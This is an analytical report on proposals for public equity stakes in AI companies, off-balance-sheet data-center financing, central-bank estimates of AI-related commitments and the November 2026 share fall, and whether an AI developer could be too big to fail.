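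A few months later, OpenAI proposed sharing gains with the public on a much larger scale. Altman had privately suggested government ownership to Trump's officials in early 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold shares in AI companies for citizens' benefit. On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces" of the companies could go to the public. By early July OpenAI was considering giving the government 5 percent of its shares and wanted other developers to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The talks were still at a very early stage.

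Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much, and he wanted it to be compulsory. His bill, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and give the government votes and board seats (Fortune, 2026). Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, also argued for taking half the companies' equity, so the idea had supporters on the populist right as well as the left.

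The two plans differ enormously in size. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion at the time. A 5 percent stake would then be worth about $42 billion, or roughly $125 per American. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay everyone $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reported. The payments would total about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of the fund. Developers that lose money rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to rely on the profitable companies in it or sell shares.

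Neither plan is a bailout. The companies would hand over shares and receive no money, so nobody would escape a loss. Daniel Horowitz objected in a polemical column for Blaze Media (2026), a conservative outlet, that the stake would make a later bailout more likely. Once the public owned part of the industry, he argued, politicians could justify every subsidy, guarantee and bailout as a way to protect the public's stake. Axios raised a related concern that the government would have a conflict of interest if it owned part of a company whose models it might need to keep off the market.

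Horowitz's argument is more convincing for a large stake than a small one. No government would spend $100 billion to save a $42 billion investment for financial reasons alone, but politicians might have other reasons, especially if the shares sat in accounts that voters could check. One option under discussion was to put them in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A crash would then cause losses in millions of family accounts, and the families would have a reason to ask for help. Under Sanders's plan the government would have far more to lose, though its votes and board seats might let it stop a company from borrowing recklessly.

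Supporters reply that the public should share the gains from a technology that could disrupt many lives. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which later endorsed the House resolution, told Nolan that the public deserves "both a voice and a material stake" in the change, but he left open whether shares are the right instrument. Another argument for a stake is that if the public is likely to pay for some of the damage from a crash anyway, it should collect some of the profits beforehand, as an insurer collects premiums.

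A tax could do that without making the government a shareholder. Some critics of the stake proposed taxing AI companies' income or their output of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The government would still lose revenue in a crash, as it does when any large industry shrinks, but it wouldn't own shares in particular companies that it could rescue. Sacks, who had left his AI post by June, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His objection was mainly about surveillance and political control, and didn't involve a rescue.

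### Has a bailout already begun?

All of these proposals treat a bailout as a future event, but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies' power, thinks one is already happening. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal investments in AI companies, tax breaks for data centers, proposed financial support for data-center projects, faster government adoption of AI, and help with foreign sales. It also lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centers. The institute's directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, had made a similar case in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, and Warren cited their article in both of her letters.

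The first question is whether the recipient is failing. AI Now itself defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, but it doesn't show that any recipient on its list would have collapsed without the help. Microsoft is one of the most profitable companies in the world. Constellation Energy, which owns the Three Mile Island plant and is the borrower in that deal, is also profitable. The whole industry might shrink sharply without federal support, but a $1 billion loan is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on data centers.

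It is also hard to name anyone who has escaped a loss. A tax break makes a new data center cheaper and raises the builder's expected profit, but lenders and shareholders will still lose money if the building stands empty. The loan to Constellation is different because taxpayers would share the loss if the company defaulted. The government has taken on that risk but so far has not covered any loss.

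AI Now has a stronger argument about fair value. A tax credit gives the public no shares or repayment, and benefits such as jobs and tax revenue may be small if the company would have built the data center anyway. Companies also benefit from government help with export deals, which they don't necessarily pay for. These are good reasons to object to a subsidy, but if "bailout" covered all such subsidies, Schiff's pledge would rule out much of ordinary industrial policy, including tools that Warren wants to keep.

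Still, the institute draws attention to a risk that a pledge against bailouts can miss, which is that subsidies can increase the pressure for a bailout even though they aren't bailouts themselves. A company that builds more because of a subsidy may also borrow more, so more lenders will ask for help if demand disappoints.

### Hard cases

Five kinds of support are especially difficult to classify, and the details matter more than what the government calls them.

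Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan to a healthy company that has a 2 percent chance of defaulting each year, and a default would cost lenders half their money. The guarantee then costs taxpayers an average of $100 million a year. It is insurance if the government charges that much for it and a subsidy if the government charges nothing. If the guarantee is free, a payout after a default would bail out the lenders without any new decision. Many AI loans could default in the same crash, so a fee based on the average year may be far too low.

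A large defense contract for a failing company can be partly a bailout. Suppose the Pentagon pays $5 billion for computing it needs. If the same computing would cost $5 billion elsewhere, the contract is a purchase, even if it saves the company. If the computing would cost $3 billion elsewhere, the other $2 billion is a bailout. The timing of payment also matters, because a large advance to a company near bankruptcy is in effect a risky loan. When the work is secret and only a few companies could do it, outsiders might never learn what a fair price would have been.

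*A tax credit for all data centers.* At 35 percent, the rate of the chip credit OpenAI wanted to extend, a $10 billion data center would get its owner a $3.5 billion credit. Healthy and failing companies would both qualify, so the credit would normally be a subsidy. It would become a bailout if Congress passed it during a crash and applied it to data centers that were already finished, because it could no longer encourage anyone to build them and would mostly cover losses on buildings worth less than they cost.

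*A federal share purchase.* In the first column of the table, the government could pay $10 billion for a third of the company. With the new cash, the company's assets would exceed its debts by $30 billion, so the stake would be worth what the public paid. In the second column, the government could pay $15 billion for all the shares, but the assets would then exceed the debts by only $5 billion. The public would lose $10 billion, and the lenders would gain that amount because they could now expect full repayment. This would be a bailout even though the old shareholders would lose everything.

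The government's 2025 purchase of Intel shares looks more like the first deal, because Intel was solvent. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was close to $25. The price had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios, but a later gain doesn't determine whether a purchase was a bailout. The government also profited from its 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG. Private investors had been unwilling to finance that rescue on similar terms, and it saved AIG's trading partners from heavy losses.

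*An interest-rate cut* is not a bailout, even when officials know it will help some failing companies. If the Federal Reserve lowered rates by one percentage point and the company's rates fell by the same amount, the company would save $800 million a year on its $80 billion of debt. That might keep it in business. But homebuyers, small businesses and the company's competitors would also pay less interest, and the Federal Reserve would not take on any of the company's debt.

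Emergency lending to a whole market is harder to judge, because a "market" can be very small. A programme that lends against all kinds of corporate bonds helps thousands of companies, but one limited to data-center bonds might help only a few companies and their investors. The loan terms matter even more than the size of the market. Suppose certain bonds would sell for only 70 cents on the dollar, but the Federal Reserve lent bondholders the full face value and could claim only the bonds if they didn't repay. The bondholders could keep the cash and give up the bonds, so the programme would be a bailout no matter how many investors could use it.

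## AI debt outside company balance sheets and the November share-price fall

The market for bonds backed by data centers is already large. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns the data center and borrows against it. The technology company that will use the building promises to rent it, and lenders rely on that promise. Because the vehicle is the borrower, the loan does not appear as debt in the technology company's accounts.

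Schiff's warning of a financial crisis depends heavily on how much of this borrowing there is and who would bear the losses. Three central banks published estimates in November 2026, while AI companies' share prices were falling.

### How the debt stays off the balance sheet

Private investment firms and companies in the industry usually own most of the vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2026). They raise the debt through private placements, which are sales of bonds to a small group of large investors. The tenant is often a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that build and run data centers on the largest scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet. The tenant typically holds a minority stake in the vehicle and signs a long lease or agrees to buy the center's computing capacity.

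The vehicle then uses the rent to pay its lenders. Many of them are private credit funds, investment funds that lend in place of banks, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), an analysis by staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. A guarantee from the hyperscaler can help the vehicle borrow almost as if it were a large, safe company. The BIS staff call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but mostly do not appear in corporate accounts.

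American accounting rules allow this. A company has to include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts only if it both controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle's finances and stands to take a significant share of its losses or gains. A hyperscaler with a minority stake can leave the debts out if its partner makes those decisions. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, the lease also doesn't count as a liability until the building goes into use. After that, the company records the rent it has committed to pay, but leaves out rent for optional renewals unless it is reasonably certain to renew. A guarantee generally adds little or nothing to recorded liabilities while the company thinks it probably won't have to pay.

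### Meta's data center in Louisiana

Meta used all of these rules for Hyperion, a $27 billion data center in Louisiana. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, whose funds own 80 percent, while Meta owns 20 percent. Lichtenberg reports that the bonds that paid for the project were rated A+, well within investment grade, and yielded 6.58 percent. At that rate, $27 billion of debt costs about $1.8 billion a year in interest. Meta could have borrowed in its own name for roughly one percentage point less, so the structure costs perhaps $270 million a year more than ordinary bonds.

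In return, Meta committed to renting the campus for only four years after completion, with options to renew. Few lenders would make a loan that runs until 2049 on the basis of a four-year lease, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small advisory firm's analysis of company filings, puts Meta's guarantees at a maximum of $28 billion. Meta has recorded no liability for the Louisiana guarantee because it considers payment "not probable".

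To see who would lose, suppose Meta leaves while the venture still owes $25 billion, and the guarantee covers any fall in the campus's value below that amount. These figures are illustrative and are not the contract's terms.

| | Campus sells for 30 | Campus sells for 10 | Campus sells for 10 and Meta can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds of the sale | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Payment from Meta | 0 | 15 | 0 |
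| **Lenders receive** | **25** | **25** | **10** |
| **Lenders lose** | **0** | **0** | **15** |
| **Left for the owners** | **5** | **0** | **0** |

If the campus has kept its value, Meta can leave without paying anything under the guarantee, and the owners divide what remains after the debt is repaid, with $4 billion going to Blue Owl's funds and $1 billion to Meta. If the value has collapsed, Meta covers the lenders' loss and the owners lose their investment. The lenders lose money only if Meta is in serious financial trouble or if the value falls after the guarantee expires. By then the venture should have repaid much of the debt, but some will still be outstanding.

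The guarantee therefore makes repayment of the bonds depend largely on Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world. The bonds are also safer because the $27 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling equipment, which should last much longer than the chips Meta will put inside.

A project in Ohio has a much weaker tenant, OpenAI, which is to rent a campus from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. On 17 August 2026, Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion. Nvidia has to pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. OpenAI loses money and has to keep raising more, so Nvidia is much more likely to have to pay than Meta is. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would also lose a major customer just as it had to pay.

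### When suppliers finance their customers

Nvidia's guarantee is one form of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. More often, the supplier buys shares in the customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a $7 billion profit before other expenses. But the sales only returned the $10 billion it had invested, so it now has $3 billion less cash than before and a stake in the developer. The deal made money only if that stake is worth more than $3 billion.

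The stake may be worth far more than that if the developer finds enough paying customers. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses money on the shares and loses future orders.

Such ties are common, especially in large deals. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,246 AI firms and found 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. It classified a relationship as circular if the two firms also did business with each other at any time in those five years. Circular deals made up 16.1 percent of investment deals between AI firms but 46.4 percent of their value. In 64 percent of circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in. In the rest, a customer financed its supplier or the two firms sold things to each other.

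Nearly half the money was in deals where at least one investor also traded with the company it funded, but this does not mean that nearly half the money returned to the investors. If ten investors put $10 billion into a developer and only one of them sold it chips, Frost and colleagues counted the whole $10 billion. They also counted deals with no purchase attached, as long as the two firms traded at some point in the period.

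Frost and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation. A chip supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its chips and how fast the customer is growing, so it may judge the risk better than a bank. Carmakers have long lent to car buyers, and nobody considers those sales fake. But a car buyer usually repays the loan from wages, which don't come from the carmaker, while an AI developer may be able to repay its investors only if other investors keep buying its shares.

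Circular deals also make it harder for outsiders to judge demand, as the European Central Bank warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). A sale to a customer the seller has financed is weaker evidence that people want AI services than a sale to a customer with outside income. Circular deals affect reported profits too. Lichtenberg notes that Alphabet and Amazon, which own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, record a gain when its valuation rises. A higher valuation for Anthropic, which loses money, can therefore make two of its suppliers look more profitable.

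Some chipmakers guarantee the resale value of their chips so that developers can use them as collateral for loans. The Federal Reserve describes this practice in its November report, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Such a guarantee is likely to cost the chipmaker most when demand for its new chips is also falling, because a glut would lower the prices of both old and new chips.

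### What the central banks counted

On 13 November, the Federal Reserve published its first detailed look at data-center borrowing. It found that seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The companies also had more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. These commitments are off-balance-sheet, meaning that the companies do not record them as debt.

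The ECB followed on 18 November and the Bank of England on 26 November. The Bank of England's report can't have inspired Schiff's plan, which Semafor had reported three days earlier. The other two reports appeared before his *Wall Street Journal* article of 19 November.

| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $3 trillion | More than $4 trillion | Slightly more than $4 trillion |
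| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
| Recorded debt | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Commitments | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | All off-balance-sheet commitments, by the ECB's estimate | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities |

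*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Bank's list of companies, and *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its list of obligations. The backup facilities are promises to provide money if a project runs short.

The sum of the three totals, about $11 trillion, would be meaningless because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle appear in all of them. A single Microsoft lease could be counted three times.

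Much of the gap of about $1 trillion between the Federal Reserve's and the ECB's figures may come from Anthropic, the only company the ECB added. Anthropic's planned obligations of at least $518 billion would account for more than half of the gap. However, the two banks also used different methods, and Anthropic can cancel some of its plans.

Counting both a developer and its suppliers creates another problem. Anthropic plans to pay Broadcom $161 billion, and Broadcom presumably has to order parts and manufacturing to fill those orders. Each company would have to pay even if the other didn't, but their commitments cover the same chips, so adding them together overstates how much computing the industry has agreed to buy.

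The Bank of England's total is almost identical to the ECB's, but it includes ordinary debt and leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom, which have very large supply contracts. The published accounts don't make clear how much of the $4 trillion is debt, but the Federal Reserve's seven companies give an idea of the scale. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said on 16 November that their recorded debt would probably exceed $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had passed that level by the middle of the year. The disagreement is small beside commitments of more than $3 trillion, although the Federal Reserve says these are "not directly comparable" with debt.

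AI companies' open borrowing has also risen very quickly. The Federal Reserve found that companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This partly shows how much of Schiff's trillion dollars of annual investment is borrowed. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the exact share, because some of the new debt may replace old debt or pay for construction in later years. Even so, borrowing on this scale is hard to reconcile with the industry paying for itself mainly out of profits.

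The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of the investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion in bonds in 2026, or about 8 percent of the investment-grade total. The percentages differ because the Bank of England counts only hyperscalers and uses a worldwide total, while the Federal Reserve also counts other technology companies and excludes banks, which are among the largest bond issuers, from its total.

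*Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026), a BIS bulletin from 27 October, reports that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements fund a rising share of AI infrastructure spending.

### Why "hidden debt" is a loose name

Companies disclose the $3 trillion of commitments in the notes to their accounts, and most of it is not debt in the ordinary sense, though people sometimes call it hidden debt. Cape Fear Advisors added up the commitments in seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, close to the Federal Reserve's figure. It found $1.14 trillion of leases that had not begun, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies.

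The largest category, purchase contracts, consists mostly of future orders. Microsoft or Alphabet will receive chips, electricity or other goods for the money, whereas a company that had borrowed $1.93 trillion would already have spent the cash and would owe interest. Some of the orders are also unrelated to AI. Alphabet's $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts, for example, probably includes video and sports rights.

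Guarantees for other companies are the closest to what most people would consider hidden debt, and they make up only about 4 percent of the total. Including Nvidia's $105 billion Ohio guarantee, signed after the date of the filings, raises that to about 7 percent. These guarantees could be the most dangerous part of the total, because the guarantor has to pay when another company fails and gets little in return.

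The $3 trillion is also a maximum, and companies may not have to pay it for many years. If $1 trillion of rent were due in equal payments over 15 years, a company could cover it by setting aside about $692 billion today at 5 percent interest. The maximum also includes both the rent on Meta's Louisiana campus and the guarantee of the campus's value. Meta could owe both if it left early, but the longer it stays and pays rent, the less likely it is to have to pay on the guarantee.

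Calling these commitments "debt" is still partly accurate, because a company can't walk away from a take-or-pay contract when demand is lower than expected. Developers and suppliers also borrow against these promises, so their lenders depend on the payments. If profits fall short, the ECB expects AI debts to move gradually onto the companies' balance sheets and damage their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup's decision in December 2007 to move $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books to prevent downgrades and forced sales.

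Hyperion resembles Citigroup's vehicles more in its accounting than in its timing. Citigroup's vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and when lenders refused to renew it, Citigroup had to act within months. Hyperion's bonds don't fall due for decades. Meta would recognize the cost gradually, as its leases began and any losses on the guarantee became probable.

"Hidden" better describes who would ultimately bear the losses. Meta's filings disclose its guarantee but not which insurance companies own the bonds or how much those insurers borrowed to buy them. Barr warned that this lack of information can make sell-offs worse, because investors who don't know where the risk lies may sell everything that might contain it.

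### Who holds the risk

The biggest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to the AI boom, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by EconoTimes. The total covers utilities, private credit funds and special-purpose vehicles as well as data-center developers and technology companies. It measures how much the lenders have at stake and can't be added to the $3 trillion, because some of their loans depend on the same leases that appear in the companies' commitments.

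The figure is also not a forecast of losses, because it counts a dollar lent to Microsoft the same as a dollar lent to a half-built data center. It is far above an earlier Chicago Fed estimate that large banks had committed about $450 billion in business loans to AI-related companies in late 2025. Borrowers had drawn only $150 billion of that. But the newer count includes utilities and private credit funds, among others, so the difference doesn't show that banks doubled their AI lending in a year.

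High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment companies that lend mostly to smaller businesses) and other private lenders hold most of the riskier debt, according to Lichtenberg, but banks finance many of these lenders. The ECB similarly judges that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in the value of AI assets, but that losses could reach them through other financial firms.

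Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, argues that this way of funding AI is safer than it looks. Torsten Slok is chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm that is also a large private lender. He points out that pension funds and insurers need investments that last for decades, whereas bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. A pension fund that owes benefits in 20 years can wait for a data center to become profitable.

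That argument is persuasive for Hyperion's buildings and bonds. It applies less well to chips, which may be obsolete in a few years, and not all private lenders have such patient investors. According to 樊, business development companies had recently fallen in price, and investors were withdrawing more than they put in while funds limited withdrawals. Those limits prevent a sudden run, but they may also keep savers from getting money out when they need it. A fund that keeps losing investors will eventually lend less, even if none of its loans has defaulted.

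The largest technology companies could also absorb much of the damage. Until recently, they earned enough to pay for most of their investment, and the Federal Reserve expects they may take on losses in a downturn through their leases and guarantees. This would protect lenders as long as the companies could bear the losses.

### The November fall in share prices

Share prices fell sharply on 5 November and again in the week ending 20 November. Companies in the Nasdaq composite, a technology-heavy index of several thousand shares, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the second fall, Morningstar reported. Prices had partly rebounded by 26 November. This loss is unrelated to the commitments of about the same size that the ECB and the Bank of England counted, which are money that companies may have to pay.

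A much larger figure, nearly $9 trillion, comes from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The calculation, index and period behind it are unknown. It is more than twice the Nasdaq's loss in the week ending 20 November, so it would have to cover a longer period, more markets or both. It could also be a total of separate falls that ignores the recoveries between them. If shares worth $100 fell to $90, recovered to $98 and then fell to $88, the falls would total $20, but investors would have lost only $12. Nobody can check the figure without knowing how it was calculated, so it is poor evidence for or against a bailout.

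Totals for a single day, such as 5 November, can also differ widely and still be correct. Suppose ten AI companies together worth $25 trillion fall by 4 percent while the whole American market, worth $75 trillion, falls by 2 percent. One newspaper could report a loss of $1 trillion for AI companies and another a loss of $1.5 trillion for all shares. A third might use the day's lowest price instead of the closing price and report an even larger loss. A worldwide total would be different too. Two such figures are comparable only if they cover the same companies and times.

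Morningstar reported that Nvidia led the swings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the company was due to report quarterly results on 17 November, in the middle of the worst week. The resignation could help explain the second fall but not the first, which happened a week earlier. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the wider volatility partly to doubts about how fast companies can build data centers and how much profit their investments will bring. It also mentions higher energy prices and the prospect of higher interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today.

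The Bank found that hedge funds made some of the moves larger by cutting their borrowing. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB was also worried that cheaper AI models could undercut the companies whose high earnings investors were counting on. Both explanations could be true, and analysts usually have trouble separating the causes of a fall like this.

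The central bank warnings may have contributed to the fall. The Federal Reserve's report came out on a Friday, Barr spoke about it the following Monday and the ECB published its own on Wednesday, all just before or during the week of the largest recorded loss. But professional investors had been worried long before then, and the warnings probably contained little that many of them hadn't already considered. In a Federal Reserve survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87 percent named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May.

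### How losses spread

When a share price falls, the company doesn't miss a payment and shareholders can't demand their money back. If they bought the shares with their own savings, they bear the loss themselves and no creditor goes unpaid, though they may spend less, which hurts shops and employers.

A fall in share prices can force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell, which pushes prices down further. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 million of shares, of which $75 million comes from a loan and $25 million from its investors. If the shares fall by 20 percent, the fund has $80 million of shares and still owes $75 million, so the investors have only $5 million left. To get back to its original ratio of debt to investors' money, the fund must sell $60 million of shares, three quarters of what it still owns, and use the money to repay the loan. The Bank of England warned that a more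 severe fall could also force investors to sell government bonds, which would make borrowing more expensive for countries that have nothing to do with AI.

A default works differently because a creditor was counting on the payment. If a tenant stops paying rent, the vehicle can't pay its bondholders. An insurer that owns the bonds may then have too little capital and stop lending to other companies. A private credit fund may fail to repay its bank. These lenders have lenders of their own, and if none of them knows who holds the bad loans, they may all cut back on lending at once. In AI financing, BIS staff say this could start if investors refuse to refinance a vehicle's debt or if a guarantor suddenly has to pay.

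The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it will do. Nasdaq companies lost about $5 trillion in market value between 2000 and 2002, not much more than in the week ending 20 November 2026, although the market was far smaller in the early 2000s. The recession of 2001 was short and mild. The first losses on American mortgages in 2007 were much smaller, but many fell on banks and funds that had borrowed heavily, and the recession that followed was the worst since the 1930s. AI now has some features of both periods, with very high share prices and growing debt.

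Each kind of loss can also make the other worse. OpenAI pays many of its bills with money from investors, not customers. If a long fall in share prices made investors unwilling to provide more, OpenAI might be unable to pay rent in Ohio, and Nvidia would then have to honor its guarantee. That would reduce Nvidia's profits and probably its share price, which could make it harder for Nvidia to support other customers. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said on 16 November that the Fed's staff had started to model several possible futures for AI, including one in which it disappoints.

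By late November, most of this had not happened. The Bank of England found that the fall in shares had done little damage in other markets. It did see wider credit spreads among lower-rated AI borrowers, according to EconoTimes, meaning that lenders were already charging weaker companies more interest relative to safe government bonds. Given Schiff's warning, the wider spreads are more worrying than the trillions lost in share value, because a developer that must refinance its debt at a much higher rate could default even with all its data centers full.

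## Whether an AI company is too big to fail

If a large AI developer defaulted, the government would have to judge how much its collapse would hurt everyone else. Bank regulators have made such judgments for decades. The criteria they wrote for finance also help explain why a trillion-dollar company might fail without causing a crisis, while the failure of a much smaller company might cause one.

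### What regulators look for

Regulators call a financial firm systemically important when its failure would seriously disrupt the financial system and the wider economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among governments, attributes this risk to a firm's size, complexity and links with other firms. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the IMF, BIS and FSB wrote for the G20 governments after the financial crisis, uses three criteria: size, links and substitutability (how easily other firms could provide the same service).

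A firm's size alone is a poor guide to whether its failure would cause a crisis. A huge firm with little debt and plenty of competitors can close without one, because its shareholders bear most of the loss and its customers go elsewhere. A much smaller firm would cause a crisis by closing if it settled trades for every bank on Wall Street. According to the 2009 guidance, a group of small firms can also do as much damage as one large firm if the same shock hits them all.

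The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the international standard for the largest banks, turns similar ideas into a score. The score is the average of a bank's points in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, substitutability, complexity and cross-border business. Size therefore counts for 20 percent. In each category, a bank gets 100 points for every 1 percent it holds of the sample's total, and banks that score above 130 count as globally important. A bank with 4 percent of the sample's total exposures, the measure of size, and nothing in the other categories would score 80 and fall short, while a bank a quarter as large with a 2 percent share in each of the other categories would score 180 and qualify.

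The Basel score measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is. People easily confuse the two when they discuss AI. OpenAI is more likely to fail than Microsoft, but Microsoft's failure would probably do more damage.

American law has a similar test for financial firms that aren't banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can place such a firm under Federal Reserve supervision. The council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) lists the grounds, which include size, concentration and interconnectedness. The law covers only companies whose revenue or assets are at least 85 percent financial, so a large private lender could qualify but OpenAI and Nvidia could not.

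The council has not designated a firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. In March 2026, the council proposed addressing risky activities before turning to individual firms, in *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). Under that proposal, a threat would have to be capable of inflicting "severe damage" on the broader economy, according to PolicyRisk's *FSOC Sharpens Tools to Tame Wall Street's Nonbank Behemoths*. Designation subjects a firm to stricter supervision but does not promise it a rescue.

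The IMF, BIS and FSB count a fall in share prices as a systemic event only if it disrupts lending or another financial service. Schiff (2026) points out in *No AI company is too big to fail*, the full text of his *Wall Street Journal* article, that the AI sector lost $500 billion of value in the first six days of the scandal around Nvidia and Jensen Huang. That loss was large, but it is not a systemic event on its own. His warning about banks, insurers and pension funds that finance data centers fits the definition much better.

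### The argument for a rescue

Rescuing an AI company makes economic sense only if its failure would cause large losses to others, bankruptcy could not contain those losses, and saving the company would cost less than helping the people its failure would harm.

Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who now works for the investment firm PGIM, argues that the losses would be large. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025), he said that trouble at OpenAI would "cascade through the ecosystem". In his view, Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, and OpenAI's failure would remove that fear. Chip orders would then fall, along with the value of the chips that lenders hold as collateral.

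Much of this damage might happen even with a rescue. If OpenAI failed because customers wanted less AI than it expected, Nvidia would lose orders even if the government saved OpenAI, unless taxpayers also paid for chips that nobody needed. A rescue is more useful against panic, when lenders abandon sound projects along with bad ones. That could well happen in AI, since lenders often can't tell who holds the risk. But Singh himself doesn't think OpenAI is too big to fail, because he doubts the government would rescue it.

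Whether bankruptcy could contain the losses depends on how a company raises money. The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, argues in its 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that technology companies pose less risk of contagion than banks. Shareholders provide most of OpenAI's money and can't withdraw it as bank depositors can, so a court would have more time to reorganize it than regulators have with a failing bank.

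But an insolvent developer would still need cash every day to pay for computing, and private lenders might refuse to provide it in a crash. Bankruptcy also divides the losses among creditors, and if one of those creditors is a weak bank, even an orderly court case could start a crisis.

The argument for saving an AI company is weakest when it comes to cost. Suppose a $60 billion rescue would prevent $200 billion of losses, of which $150 billion would fall on shareholders and bondholders who can afford them. The government could instead compensate everyone else in full for $50 billion, $10 billion less than the rescue. Supporters of a rescue could correctly answer that officials can save one company over a weekend, whereas finding thousands of victims takes months. But speed is a better reason for a short loan to prevent a panic than for paying a company's losses for years.

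### What an AI crash could cost

Nobody appears to have published a detailed estimate of how the failure of a single AI company would affect the economy. The available figures are for a crash of the whole market or a sudden fall in investment.

In *The Economist* in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, made the best-known estimate of the losses from a stock-market crash. If share prices fell as far as they did after the dot-com boom, American households would lose more than $20 trillion, about 70 percent of a year's GDP, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She calculated that growth in household spending would drop by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment.

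Her numbers imply that households spend about 3.5 cents less for every dollar of wealth they lose. That estimate may be too high, because the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of all shares and rich people tend to cut back less for each dollar lost. But the stock market is now much larger relative to the economy. The Open Markets Institute put the American market at more than 210 percent of GDP in March 2026, compared with 150 percent at the dot-com peak in 2000. A 40 percent fall would wipe out wealth equal to 84 percent of GDP now, compared with 60 percent then. About 60 percent of Americans own shares, the highest proportion on record.

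Schiff compares the risk with the last financial crisis and writes that the average family lost a third of its wealth between 2007 and 2010. Much of that wealth was in homes with mortgages, so a fall in prices could wipe out a family's savings and leave it in debt. By contrast, most families own their shares outright, so they could lose a lot of money in an AI crash but generally wouldn't owe a bank more than their shares are worth.

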